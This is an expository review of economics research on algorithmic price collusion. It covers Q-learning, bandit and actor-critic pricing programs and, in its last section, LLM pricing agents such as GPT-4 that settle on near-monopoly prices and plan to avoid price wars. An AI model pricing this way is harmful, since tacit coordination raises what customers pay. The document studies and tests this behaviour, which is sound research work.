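The algorithms also reached high prices in other versions of the market, though the gain was smaller. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. Part of that drop occurs because learning is harder with more sellers, since a third seller increases each table from 3,375 entries to about 50,000. With more exploration to compensate, the gain with three sellers was close to 75 percent. Lowering one seller's unit cost from 1 to 0.25 reduced the gain to 71 percent, and random swings in demand reduced it to 80 or 70 percent,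 depending on their size. A firm that entered and left the market at random reduced it further, to less than 60 percent.

Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021) found high prices in a market where sellers take turns setting prices. Each price lasts two periods, and each program responds only to its rival's current price. Conjeaud's *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2026) reports that prices in Klein's experiment ended in asymmetric cycles, with demand shifting back and forth between the sellers. Klein's sellers took turns and faced linear rather than logit demand, so high prices do not depend on simultaneous moves or on one demand formula. But Calvano and colleagues caution that having to keep a price for two periods may itself make coordination easier, and that real pricing software can change prices very quickly.

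### Prices that nobody tries

It is hard to follow 3,375 entries through hundreds of thousands of periods. A game with two prices and no memory can be worked out by hand. The payoffs resemble those of the earlier two-price game, but undercutting pays more:

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| A prices high | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| A prices low | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

Low is the better choice whatever the other seller does. Without memory there is only one situation, so each program has two entries, High and Low. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the programs count only current profit. After a program chooses a price, the entry for that price moves halfway toward the profit it just earned.

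Suppose both tables start at zero, and each program chooses its first price at random and then always chooses the price with the higher entry. If both happen to choose High first, each earns 10 and its High entry rises to 5. The Low entry is still 0, so both choose High again, and the High entry rises to 7.5, then 8.75, and so on toward 10. Neither program ever tries Low, so neither learns what Low would earn.

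This is lock-in, and it doesn't favor high prices in particular. Each program keeps charging the price it drew first because every profit is above zero, the value of the untried price. If both programs draw Low first, their Low entries climb toward 6 and they never try High. If they draw different prices, the one that drew High earns 2 every round. Its High entry rises from 0 to 1 and then toward 2, so it stays above the Low entry, and the program keeps charging a price that its rival undercuts.

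A single experiment may not be enough to break the lock-in. Suppose both sellers' High entries have reached 10 and seller A tries Low once. A earns 15, but its Low entry rises only from 0 to 7.5, so it goes back to High. Seller B's High entry falls to 6, which is still above its Low entry of 0. A second experiment while B is pricing high would raise A's Low entry to 11.25, and A would then switch to undercutting.

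*Learning to Charge More* provides the general theorem behind this example. Its sellers remember the last set of prices, start from all-zero tables and experiment until a fixed deadline. While experimenting, they follow the softmax rule, choosing each price with a probability proportional to e^(*Q*/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. After the deadline, each seller always charges the price with the highest entry.

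High prices then last forever if two conditions hold at the deadline. First, every seller's table must rank the high price first in the situations that affect later play. Second, when all sellers have just charged the high price, no other price may have an entry above the value of earning the high-price profit forever. Both conditions concern only what the tables contain, so they can hold even if undercutting would be profitable in the actual market.

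To bound the probability of this outcome, the proof follows one path, on which every seller draws the high price in every period before the deadline *T*. With *m* other prices available,

P(lock-in) ≥ Π_t Π_i 1 / (1 + *m* e^(−*y_it*/τ_t)),

where the products run over all sellers *i* and all periods *t* before *T*, and *y_it* is the least that seller *i*'s entry for the high price can have reached along this path. Each factor is the chance of drawing the high price again when its entry stands at *y_it* and all the others are still zero. In the first two periods nothing useful has been learned, so each seller's factor is 1/(*m* + 1). The bound is therefore never more than 1/16 for two sellers with two prices, or 1 in 50,625 with fifteen prices.

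With the example's profits, a learning rate of 0.5, almost no weight on the future and a temperature of 2, five periods of experimentation give a bound of about 5 percent. The same theorem applies to the competitive price if one substitutes the competitive profit. The bound is then about 3 percent, because a profit of 6 reinforces a price less strongly than a profit of 10. These bounds show that the same accident can produce either outcome, but they don't estimate how often each occurs, since the proof counts only one of many possible paths.

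Longer experimentation makes the accident much less likely. If the temperature stays at 2 for another 500 periods, the bound falls below 1 in 10,000. In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, random exploration alone updated each entry about 20 times on average, which reduced the weight of the starting value to less than 4 percent. A failure to try lower prices is therefore unlikely to explain the high prices their programs charged. The programs had tried undercutting many times, but the rival was still experimenting and changing its responses at the time. The programs could also learn that a price cut brings a low-priced reply, and this possibility needs separate tests.

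### Going down and coming back together

Even programs that have learned that undercutting is profitable may return to high prices. Suppose that both programs in the two-price game have sometimes charged Low while the other charged High, and that each program's entries are now High = 9 and Low = 11. Both charge Low in the next round. Each earns 6 instead of the 15 it earned by undercutting, so its Low entry falls to (11 + 6)/2 = 8.5. The High entry stays at 9 because neither program charged High. Both therefore return to High at the same time, earn 10 each and raise their High entries to 9.5.

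Neither program has responded to the other's price, since neither can see it. They move together because their entries have similar values and the same event changes both. They return to High because of a misleading comparison. The value of 9 for High comes from rounds in which the other seller also priced high, while the lower value for Low now reflects rounds in which both priced low. A seller that knew the true payoffs would choose Low whatever its rival did, because Low earns 15 rather than 10 if the rival prices high, and 6 rather than 2 if the rival prices low.

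Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this link between the learners' estimates spontaneous coupling. They approximated the learning of memoryless programs with a continuous-time process, which let them prove where it goes without simulating every random choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the two-price game, ε-greedy Q-learners can enter cycles in which both cooperate most of the time. They can't cooperate permanently while they keep exploring, because a program facing a rival that never changes its price will eventually learn that undercutting pays.

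Whether the sellers return to high prices together depends on timing. If seller A has High = 9 and Low = 11 but seller B has High = 9 and Low = 8, A undercuts alone in the first round. A's Low entry rises to 13, while B's High entry drops to 5.5 and B switches to Low. After two rounds in which both price low, A goes back to High, but B does not follow. A earns only 2, its High entry also drops to 5.5, and it returns to Low. Both Low entries then fall toward 6, which is still above the High entries of 5.5, so the sellers stay at low prices unless further experiments change their estimates. To return to high prices together, the sellers must start undercutting at almost the same time, or their estimates of High must fall slowly enough that the delay does not prevent the return.

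Conjeaud reports that in Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis, the programs cooperate when both explore rarely but not when they explore a lot. Frequent exploration keeps both entries up to date, so an outdated estimate of High cannot bring the sellers back to that price.

Competition between firms may lead each to choose more exploration, which would reduce the problem without removing it. Conjeaud studied a game in which two firms first choose their programs' exploration rates and then collect the average profits the programs earn. In simulations, the program that explored more discovered the advantage of undercutting sooner and could exploit its rival while the rival kept cooperating. Firms therefore chose more exploration than would have maximized their joint profit. But Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium of this game both firms still earn more than the competitive profit.

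These findings are in some tension with others. Conjeaud's literature review cites a proof by Dolgopolov (2024) that as the rate of ε-greedy exploration approaches zero, the only stable outcome for Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma is for both to defect. The proof concerns the extremely long run, so we may learn little from it about the cycles that programs go through before then. The memoryless programs of Calvano and colleagues also learned to compete, but they explored heavily at first and then stopped, whereas steady, rare exploration sustains the cycles. Spontaneous coupling has therefore been proven to lead some learners to high prices, but it doesn't explain the main results of Calvano and colleagues, whose programs remembered past prices.

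### Learning from prices that were not charged

Lock-in and joint return both depend on Q-learning updating only the entry for the price it has just charged. In the joint return example, one change to the update rule prevents the sellers from returning to High. Suppose that after a round in which both charge Low, each program also calculates what High would have earned. Against a rival charging Low, High would have earned 2, so the High entry falls from 9 to (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5.

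| | High | Low | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 9 | 11 | Low |
| After it, updating only the price charged | 9 | 8.5 | High |
| After it, updating both prices | 5.5 | 8.5 | Low |

The change also prevents lock-in. When both programs draw High from an all-zero table, each program's High entry rises to 5 and its Low entry rises to 7.5, because Low would have earned 15. Both switch to Low in the next round and stay there.

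Banchio and Mantegazza turn this into a general condition on learning rates. The condition concerns how fast each action's estimate changes over time, which depends on how often the action is chosen as well as on α. A Q-learner that charges High in 95 percent of rounds updates its estimate for High 19 times as often as its estimate for Low, even though α is the same for both. They prove that if every action's estimate changes at the same speed, spontaneous coupling disappears and the learners play only undominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one does better whatever the rival does. In the two-price game, High is dominated by Low.

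*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) had shown the effect in simulations of price competition. It distinguishes asynchronous learning, which updates the estimated value of only the chosen price, from synchronous learning, which updates the estimates for all prices using the profits they would have earned. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the asynchronous programs could sustain prices near the monopoly level, while the synchronous programs priced competitively.

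Synchronous learning requires information that a seller may not have. A seller sees its profit only at the price it charged, and it needs to know the demand curve to calculate its profit at every other price. But Conjeaud notes that in the experiments by Asker and colleagues, telling the programs only that demand falls as the price rises substantially reduced collusion. In the logit market, for example, a seller that sells 0.416 units at 1.775 would sell at least as many at 1.70, and so would earn at least 0.70 × 0.416, or 0.291. A program with this information can correct an entry that puts the current profit from the lower price below 0.291.

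Updating rules may not explain all high prices. Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem concerns programs that do not condition on past prices. Programs with memory could in principle learn to respond to price cuts, even if they updated every entry. Calvano and colleagues also dispute that the simulations by Asker and colleagues apply to their own. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, they attribute the difference to exploration, which was random in their programs and mechanical in those of Asker and colleagues, and maintain that asynchronous learners that explore at random do learn to collude in the strict sense.

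### Are these learners too slow and artificial to matter?

Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle when the learning rate and exploration schedule were in the middle of the range tested. That is about 97 years if each period lasts an hour. Learning is slow partly because the programs update only one of 3,375 entries at a time, and partly because a program cannot learn a stable response while its rival is still choosing many of its prices at random. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices begin to rise long before the programs settle. They chose slow, thorough learning because they were interested in what such programs eventually learn.

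The discount factor raises a related difficulty. If a period lasts an hour, even a factor of 0.95 makes profit one day later count for only 29 percent as much as profit now, and profit one week later for almost nothing. A firm is unlikely to want pricing software that ignores next week's profit, but factors very close to 1 cause numerical problems for Q-learning.

The 2021 review *Algorithmic collusion* objected more broadly that simple simulated markets allow researchers to use simple algorithms. These avoid many of the problems that arise in real applications of machine learning, and those problems could make collusion harder to learn. On this view, the experiments provide little evidence about programs that firms could use.

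Experiments with faster-learning algorithms give this objection some support. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* examines bandit algorithms, which learn from the profit of each chosen price and usually ignore rivals' past prices. One large class of them almost never chooses a price whose average past profit is clearly lower than another's. The paper proves that algorithms in this class converge to the Nash price or a neighboring price in standard market models. In its simulations, which also covered other bandit algorithms, high prices persisted only when all sellers used the same version of an algorithm called UCB, or when all used Q-learning.

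UCB ("upper confidence bound") chooses the price with the highest plausible profit, given how often it has tried each price. Identical copies can end up testing the same prices at the same time, so each sees what a price earns when the other also charges it. This resembles spontaneous coupling, except that the experiments coincide as well as the estimates. When the sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly went to the Nash level. With more than three sellers, the effect of UCB was much weaker. An ε-greedy bandit algorithm, which is closely related to Q-learning without memory, also converged to the Nash price, so small details of a learning rule can evidently decide the outcome.

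*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tests whether a more realistic learner can reach high prices on a realistic timescale. It uses soft actor-critic, a common method in modern reinforcement learning that trains two neural networks, a critic that estimates the long-run value of a price in a given situation and an actor that chooses prices. When the critic learns from one price, its estimates for similar prices change too, so the method can use a continuous range of prices without visiting thousands of separate table entries. It also learns to experiment less in situations where one choice is clearly better. Frick's agents maximized average profit, so they needed no discount factor during learning.

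Frick used the same market as Calvano and colleagues and ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, equivalent to nearly six years if prices are set hourly. Profits first fell toward the Nash level and then rose. At the end, the profit gain ranged from 10 to 60 percent and averaged about 30 percent, compared with 85 percent for the Q-learners. This average is weak evidence of coordination, because most of the permitted price range lies above the Nash price and agents that priced at random would earn at least as much.

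The better evidence comes from price cuts. Frick stopped the learning and forced one agent to make the most profitable one-period cut, then let both agents follow their learned policies. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of these tests. This share was 41 percent after 10,000 periods of training, when prices were still close to the Nash level, and 29 percent after 30,000, so it did not rise steadily. When a cut was profitable, the gain was usually on the order of hundredths of a percent of profit over 100 periods.

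These results only partly answer the objection about speed. Agents with no information about demand can learn to charge high prices and respond effectively to undercutting about 17 times faster than in the Q-learning runs that took 850,000 periods. But this happens in a minority of cases, and a firm would have to wait years to find out whether its own agent had succeeded. With three agents the average gain was about 25 percent, and with four it took about 100,000 periods before a sizable share of price cuts became unprofitable. The market was also as simple as before, with identical firms, a constant cost per unit and no random shocks to demand.

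Prices can rise much faster when the agents do not learn to respond to undercutting. Frick also tried proximal policy optimization, another common method, and its agents priced high whatever the other seller did. They reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices are set hourly.

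## Are the high prices defended by punishment, or is undercutting never tried?

When two programs both charge 1.775, either could earn more today by undercutting the other. They may keep the price high because each has learned to respond to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. Economists call this genuine collusion, and the strategy a reward-punishment scheme. Alternatively, the programs may have failed to discover a profitable way to undercut. Calvano and colleagues call this spurious collusion in their 2023 paper, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?*

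Customers pay the same in both cases, and some researchers conclude that the mechanism hardly matters. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes an argument by Abada and colleagues that the harm comes from the prices, whatever policies or learning algorithms produced them. Calvano and colleagues think the mechanism does matter, because firms would soon discard programs that grossly fail to maximize profit. The mechanism also affects where the collective objective is located. A program could carry a punishment rule into another market, whereas a chance to profit by undercutting that it hasn't discovered may exist only against one particular rival.

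### The case for punishment

The main evidence for genuine collusion is the impulse-response test. Calvano and colleagues let two programs finish learning, then forced one of them for a single period to charge the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. After that, both programs followed their learned policies again.

The rival usually cut its price too, and in most cases both prices were back where they started within five to seven periods. If both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival's next price was about 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. More than 95 percent of the forced cuts were unprofitable once later periods were included. On average, a cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent.

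After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting and argue that prices simply returning to a stable level would not first move farther away from it. Overshooting is what we would expect from punishment, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Each policy is a table with 225 separate entries, and nothing makes the entries for neighboring prices similar, so prices can take almost any path back.

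The effect of the discount factor is better evidence that punishment defends the high prices. Punishment can deter a program only if the program gives weight to future profit. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the average profit gain fell from 85 percent to 16 percent. The spacing of the permitted prices could by itself account for a gain of about 12 percent.

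Their 2023 paper uses the same reasoning to explain why other researchers had found high prices where punishment was impossible. It compares two ways of exploring in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who pay up to 2. Some programs explore at random. Others use optimistic initialization, in which every entry starts far above its true value. Any price such a program tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to another without random choices.

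Among programs without memory, those that explored at random almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with optimistic initialization ended at much higher prices. The same difference appeared among impatient programs, which remembered the last prices but gave almost no weight to the future. Patient programs that had memory and explored at random earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit, and they responded to forced price cuts by cutting their own prices. Programs with optimistic initialization that lacked memory or were impatient did not defend their high prices this way, so Calvano and colleagues classify those prices as spurious and the patient random explorers' prices as genuine.

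This comparison shows that the patient programs took into account what happens after a price cut. When such a program undercuts during learning, low profits in the following periods reduce its estimate of that price's value. But the comparison does not show that every way of undercutting is unprofitable.

### One cut that loses money and a plan that makes it

The two-price game from the previous section illustrates the gap. Each seller earns 10 if both charge High and 6 if both charge Low. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 and its rival earns 2. Suppose seller A has learned always to charge High, while seller B charges Low after any round in which A undercut it and High otherwise.

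If A undercuts once and then goes back to High, it earns 15, 2 and 10, a total of 27 over three rounds, which is less than the 30 it would earn by staying at High. But if A keeps charging Low, B responds with Low in the second round, then returns to High in the third because A did not undercut it in the second. A then earns 15 and 6 alternately, an average of 10.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, this is worth about 6 percent more than charging High forever. The pair would pass the impulse-response test even though A has a better strategy.

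Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found the same gap in nearly all the Q-learning pairs they examined. They trained 1,024 pairs in the market of Calvano and colleagues for two million periods each, then switched off learning and exploration before testing them. The high prices reappeared, with an average collusion index of 0.668, and so did the response to a forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 (92 percent). On average, the program that was forced to cut its price gained 0.035 from the cut itself and lost 0.208 afterwards.

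They then calculated each agent's best-response gain, the extra payoff it could earn by switching to the optimal policy against its partner's fixed policy. Fixing the partner's policy leaves a single-agent decision problem with 225 states, which a computer can solve exactly, taking all of the partner's reactions into account. The average gain was 17.5 percent of discounted profit, and the largest was 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both agents doing so.

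These figures seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that both programs played a best response at the usual prices in about half of their runs. The average loss from not doing so was 0.2 percent, and they concluded that even a very smart opponent could gain little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think both sets of figures are correct. The earlier procedure, as they understand it, changed one price at a time and assumed that the program then returned to its learned policy. It can therefore miss a profitable plan whose first step would lose money under that assumption, as A's first cut does in the two-price game.

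Small errors away from the usual prices can also add up. Calvano and colleagues reported an average loss of 1.8 percent across all 225 states. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain repeated in every period is worth 20 times as much as the same gain made once. Errors of this size would therefore be enough to produce a best-response gain of 17.5 percent.

The exploration schedule helps explain why the programs miss these plans. In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, each program makes only about 2,500 more random choices after its exploration rate falls to 1 percent. Most of these are single departures from the usual prices, after which both programs return to those prices by following their current policies. So a program learns a lot about cutting its price once and returning, but very little about cutting again on the way back.

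Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the result is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent has correct beliefs about what normally happens and untested beliefs about everything else. They have not proved this interpretation.

If too little experience away from the usual prices is the problem, adding more prices should make coordination worse, because the same amount of exploration then has to cover many more situations. The audit tested this prediction by dividing the same price range more finely, again with 1,024 pairs at each level:

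| Number of available prices | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.23 |

Prices fell as predicted but stayed above the Nash level. Calvano and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with a profit gain of 70 percent when agents could choose among 100 prices. The audit's index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of about 37 percent, so the difference between the two measures does not explain the discrepancy. The length of training might explain it, because Calvano and colleagues trained until the policies were stable, whereas the audit always stopped after two million periods.

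Unlike the original experiment, the audit also restarted each pair from random prices every 10,000 periods, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without restarts, using the original stopping rule. A single price cut was unprofitable in all five, but the average best-response gain was still 10.4 percent. More complete training may therefore remove much of the gap, although five pairs are too few to show how much.

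### Does the response depend on what provoked it?

The audit also forced programs to raise their prices to the monopoly level for one period. This helps the rival, which sells more. Yet in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and both prices then returned to their usual level, much as they did after a price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that Epivent and Lambin had already reported such price wars after price increases.

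This does not rule out a punishment scheme. Calvano and colleagues point out that some standard strategies in collusion theory also punish price increases. One is the grim trigger, which charges a high price until anyone departs from it, then the Nash price forever. But they admit it is puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

A simpler explanation for the similar responses is that most pairs of programs can settle into only one pattern of prices. The programs are frozen and remember only the last pair of prices, so each state always leads to the same next state. Because there are only 225 states, the programs must eventually repeat one and then continue in a cycle, which may be a single constant pair of prices. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, or 89 percent, there was just one such attractor, and all 225 states led to it. These pairs therefore return to their usual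 prices after any disturbance to prices.

To check whether any two tables of this size would behave this way, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random values.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states that lead to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Tests in which prices returned exactly | 99.2% | 70.4% |
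| Average number of periods until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns to a collusion index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Seven out of ten tests ended in a return even when no agent had learned anything, so a return is weak evidence of punishment. Training did make returns faster and more reliable, and made high prices more likely at the end.

A single attractor is also compatible with punishment, because a scheme that punishes briefly and then forgives would lead back to high prices from every state. Calvano and colleagues found that 92 percent of their own pairs returned from all 225 states, and took this as a sign that the programs could resume cooperation after any disruption. The best-response gain is therefore more informative than the shape of the basin, because it measures whether the response makes undercutting unprofitable.

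The audit showed that the programs could have represented a proper punishment rule. Two such rules, written by hand into tables of the same size, both worked as intended. One charged the Nash price for as long as the rival undercut and then forgave it, and the other was a grim trigger. In contrast, the learned tables looked almost random away from the usual prices. On average, the correlation between an agent's price and the best reply to the rival's last price was only 0.18.

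Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then had the trained agents play against a grim trigger strategy, which began by cooperating and punished any undercutting permanently. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents had undercut it, and they never returned to cooperation. This mainly shows that the agents' behavior did not carry over to new partners. They could no longer learn, and they had only ever played against one partner. In a broader test, they did badly against all nine opponents, with an average collusion index of 0.155. Even against an opponent that always charged the monopoly price, the index was only 0.22.

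The evidence suggests that punishment only partly defends the high prices. The programs' responses make a single price cut unprofitable, so the collusion is not simply spurious. But the responses do not deter a seller that plans several periods ahead, so the high prices may last only until one firm looks for better software. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this incomplete deterrence.

### Would continuous prices make a difference?

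The argument about a finite number of states does not apply to Frick's agents, which choose from a continuous range of prices. After a forced cut, the rival typically cut its price for one period. The two agents then raised their prices gradually, matching each other, until they returned to their original prices. The average response in the paper covers only the minority of tests in which the cut was unprofitable. In about 20 percent of the simulations with profitable cuts, the rival responded similarly, but too weakly to deter the cut.

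In one run that Frick examined closely, the policies had two resting points, one at a high price and one at the Nash price. Small departures from the high price led back to it, and larger ones led to the Nash price. In this run, unlike in most of the Q-learning pairs, where prices ended up depended on what a seller did. Other runs had one or two resting points.

Frick's tests only partly distinguish genuine collusion from incomplete deterrence. They used one-period price cuts, and 83 percent of the cuts that were unprofitable remained so when the agent kept the same low price for five periods. But seller A in the two-price game would also pass the five-period test, because undercutting for five rounds and then stopping earns it 59 over six rounds, compared with 60 for staying at High, even though undercutting forever would earn it more. One-period cuts were also unprofitable at least as often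 early in training, when prices were barely elevated.

A researcher could test this by freezing one agent and training a new one against it until the new agent's profit stops rising. If the new agent earns no more than the frozen agent's original partner did, that would be strong evidence that punishment protects the high price, though a failed search is weaker proof than the exact calculation available for Q-learning tables.

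### High prices without threats or mistakes

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that high prices require neither punishment nor a failure to maximize profit, contrary to the assumption behind both readings of the Q-learning experiments. One seller, the leader, commits to a no-regret learning algorithm, which earns about as much as the best single price would have in hindsight. The other, the follower, then chooses a pricing policy that does well against that algorithm. The follower can even draw its prices from a fixed probability distribution, which cannot contain a threat because it does not depend on what the leader does.

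A small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the product costs nothing to make, one buyer will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The follower charges exactly 1 with probability 0.37. Otherwise, it picks a random price between 0.37 and 1, with the odds set so that its overall chance of charging more than any price *p* in that range is 0.37/*p*. A leader that charges *p* then earns *p* × 0.37/*p* = 0.37 on average, whichever *p* it picks. A slight change to the follower's probabilities makes the highest prices the most profitable for the leader, so it learns to charge just under 1.

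The leader then sells only when the follower charges 1, and the follower sells the rest of the time at an average price of 0.58. Each earns about 0.37, for a total of about 0.74, or 2/e, whereas competition would have left them with almost nothing. The paper reports numerical evidence that the two sellers can obtain at least this fraction of the monopoly price.

The paper proves that the two sellers' choices of algorithm can be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither would earn more by switching algorithms alone. The proof has the leader use a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, which also could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another, and the follower use a suitably chosen lottery. The follower does lose sales to the leader, but if it always charged 0.99 to win them back, the leader would soon learn to undercut that price. This reaction discourages aggressive pricing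 much as a threat would, although it results only from the leader learning which price earns the most.

The result depends on one seller committing to an algorithm before the other chooses its policy. In the simple market where the cheaper seller takes all the demand, the paper proves that prices become competitive if both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that favor the prices with the best average record.

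In financial markets, punishment and mistakes can each sustain high profits. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, study traders with private information about what an asset is worth. A trader who buys heavily on good news pushes the price up and reveals part of that information, so it earns more by trading cautiously. Competition weakens this caution because other traders can take the profit that one trader leaves. In the simulations, traders that use reinforcement learning still earn more than they would under competition, without any agreement or communication.

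The paper identifies two mechanisms, which an earlier version from October 2023 calls collusion through punishment threat and collusion through biased learning. Under the first, the traders use price-trigger strategies. A trader cannot see its rivals' orders, only a price that also reflects orders from people who trade for unrelated reasons. It trades cautiously while the price stays within the range expected when every trader is cautious, and aggressively for a time if the price leaves that range. Random orders can also push the price out of the range, so punishment may follow when no trader has deviated. This is another reason why a response to harmless events does not rule out genuine punishment.

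With biased learning, the traders make the same kinds of errors when they estimate how profitable their actions are. A Fair Observer article on the research calls these homogenized learning biases. In a workshop discussion of the paper, Yang (2025) compares the price-trigger equilibrium with an experience-based equilibrium, in which each strategy is the best one judged by the trader's own experience. The experience-based equilibrium is close to the self-confirming equilibrium that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest for pricing programs.

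### In the agent or in the pair?

If each agent has its own strategy for keeping prices high, two agents from different training runs should be able to keep them high together. The rematching test checks this by pairing frozen agents with partners they did not train with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 such pairs, the average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and about 7 percent of the pairs priced below the Nash level. The index was about as low, at 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the drop was not simply due to differences in the agents' earlier prices.

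Calvano and colleagues had paired their programs with new partners too, but left learning on. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then rose again as the programs adapted. It reached a slightly lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. In these Q-learning markets, then, the high price is a collective objective of the pair, and a program can't take it to a new partner. A firm that replaced its program with the same algorithm trained in another run would probably lose the high price until the two programs had learned to coordinate again.

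Individual agents can also keep prices high without any punishment. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and colleagues found in 2022 that collusion survived in new contexts when each program could observe only its own last price. Such a program cannot observe a rival's price cut, so it cannot respond to one directly.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, high prices depend on pairing a seller that learns with one that commits to drawing its prices from a suitable fixed distribution. The theorem covers every no-regret algorithm, so prices would stay high if the learner were replaced with another of that kind. The collective objective is again a property of the pair, but it doesn't depend on two particular programs with a shared history.

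Frick leaves rematching to future work, so it is unknown whether his agents' responses to price cuts would work with a new partner. The same test would be useful for Dou and colleagues' traders. A price trigger is part of a trader's own policy, but it will work with new partners only if their normal trading keeps the price within the range the trader expects. Biased learning might survive rematching more easily, because traders that learned the same way would bring the same errors to any new market.

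## Do high prices also emerge among language models and in real markets?

The Q-learning programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices. A firm can now automate its pricing with a large language model instead. This is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained to follow instructions. Because the model is already trained, the firm doesn't have to wait for it to learn from scratch.

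### An agent that reads instructions and takes notes

Unlike a Q-learner, which changes its table of estimates after every period, a language model keeps the same parameters as it sets prices and adapts only through the text it receives. Each period, an ordinary program sends the model its instructions, the unit cost and a record of recent prices and profits, and the model replies with a price. The model keeps no memory between these exchanges, so researchers ask it to write notes, which the program copies into the next text.

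Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as the only seller in a market. It settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could keep its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after each period.

A Q-learner's reward is a number that its code calculates, whereas a language model is given its goal in words, such as "maximize profit in the long run". Checking that no agent has the collective outcome as its goal therefore requires reading the prompts. Even a prompt that never mentions rivals isn't enough to show this, because the model's training text includes textbook accounts of competition and cartels. As a result, two agents may start with similar ideas about pricing before either has sold anything.

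### Two prompts and two price levels

Fish and colleagues used the same two-seller market as Calvano and colleagues, with a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices but not the demand formula, and was not told that the other seller was a program. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models to find the monopoly price in every trial run without a competitor.

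They compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. One, which we call the profit prompt, added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. The other, the undercutting prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor's price usually increases sales.

Both prompts led to prices above the Nash price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, a collusion index of 0.48. The profit prompt led to significantly higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. The undercutting prompt did not work by giving the agent new information, since agents with each prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more.

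If agents set one price per hour, 300 periods take less than two weeks, while the Q-learners would need about 97 years. This largely answers the objection that learning to charge high prices takes too long to matter.

It is less clear how high prices would be with other models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model released two years after the original runs. The average price was 1.79, which gives a collusion index of 0.70, but the average profit gain was only 43 percent. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, the profit gain would have been 89 percent, so prices must have varied widely across runs, sellers or periods.

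*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with both prompts using DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were again significantly higher with the profit prompt, but closer to competitive levels than in the original experiment. With that prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5 percent above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the Nash price. The effect of the wording therefore carried over to another developer's model, but the high price level only partly did.

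### Do the agents avoid price wars?

The agents may keep their prices high partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans and found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. Such sentences were more common with the profit prompt.

To test whether these sentences affect prices, the researchers went back to an early period of each run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Since they erased the other notes in both cases, the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

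The inserted warning had a larger effect in runs with the undercutting prompt. The effect in those runs was 0.058, about a quarter of the amount by which their final prices exceeded the Nash price. The effect might build up over many periods, but the experiment measured only the next price.

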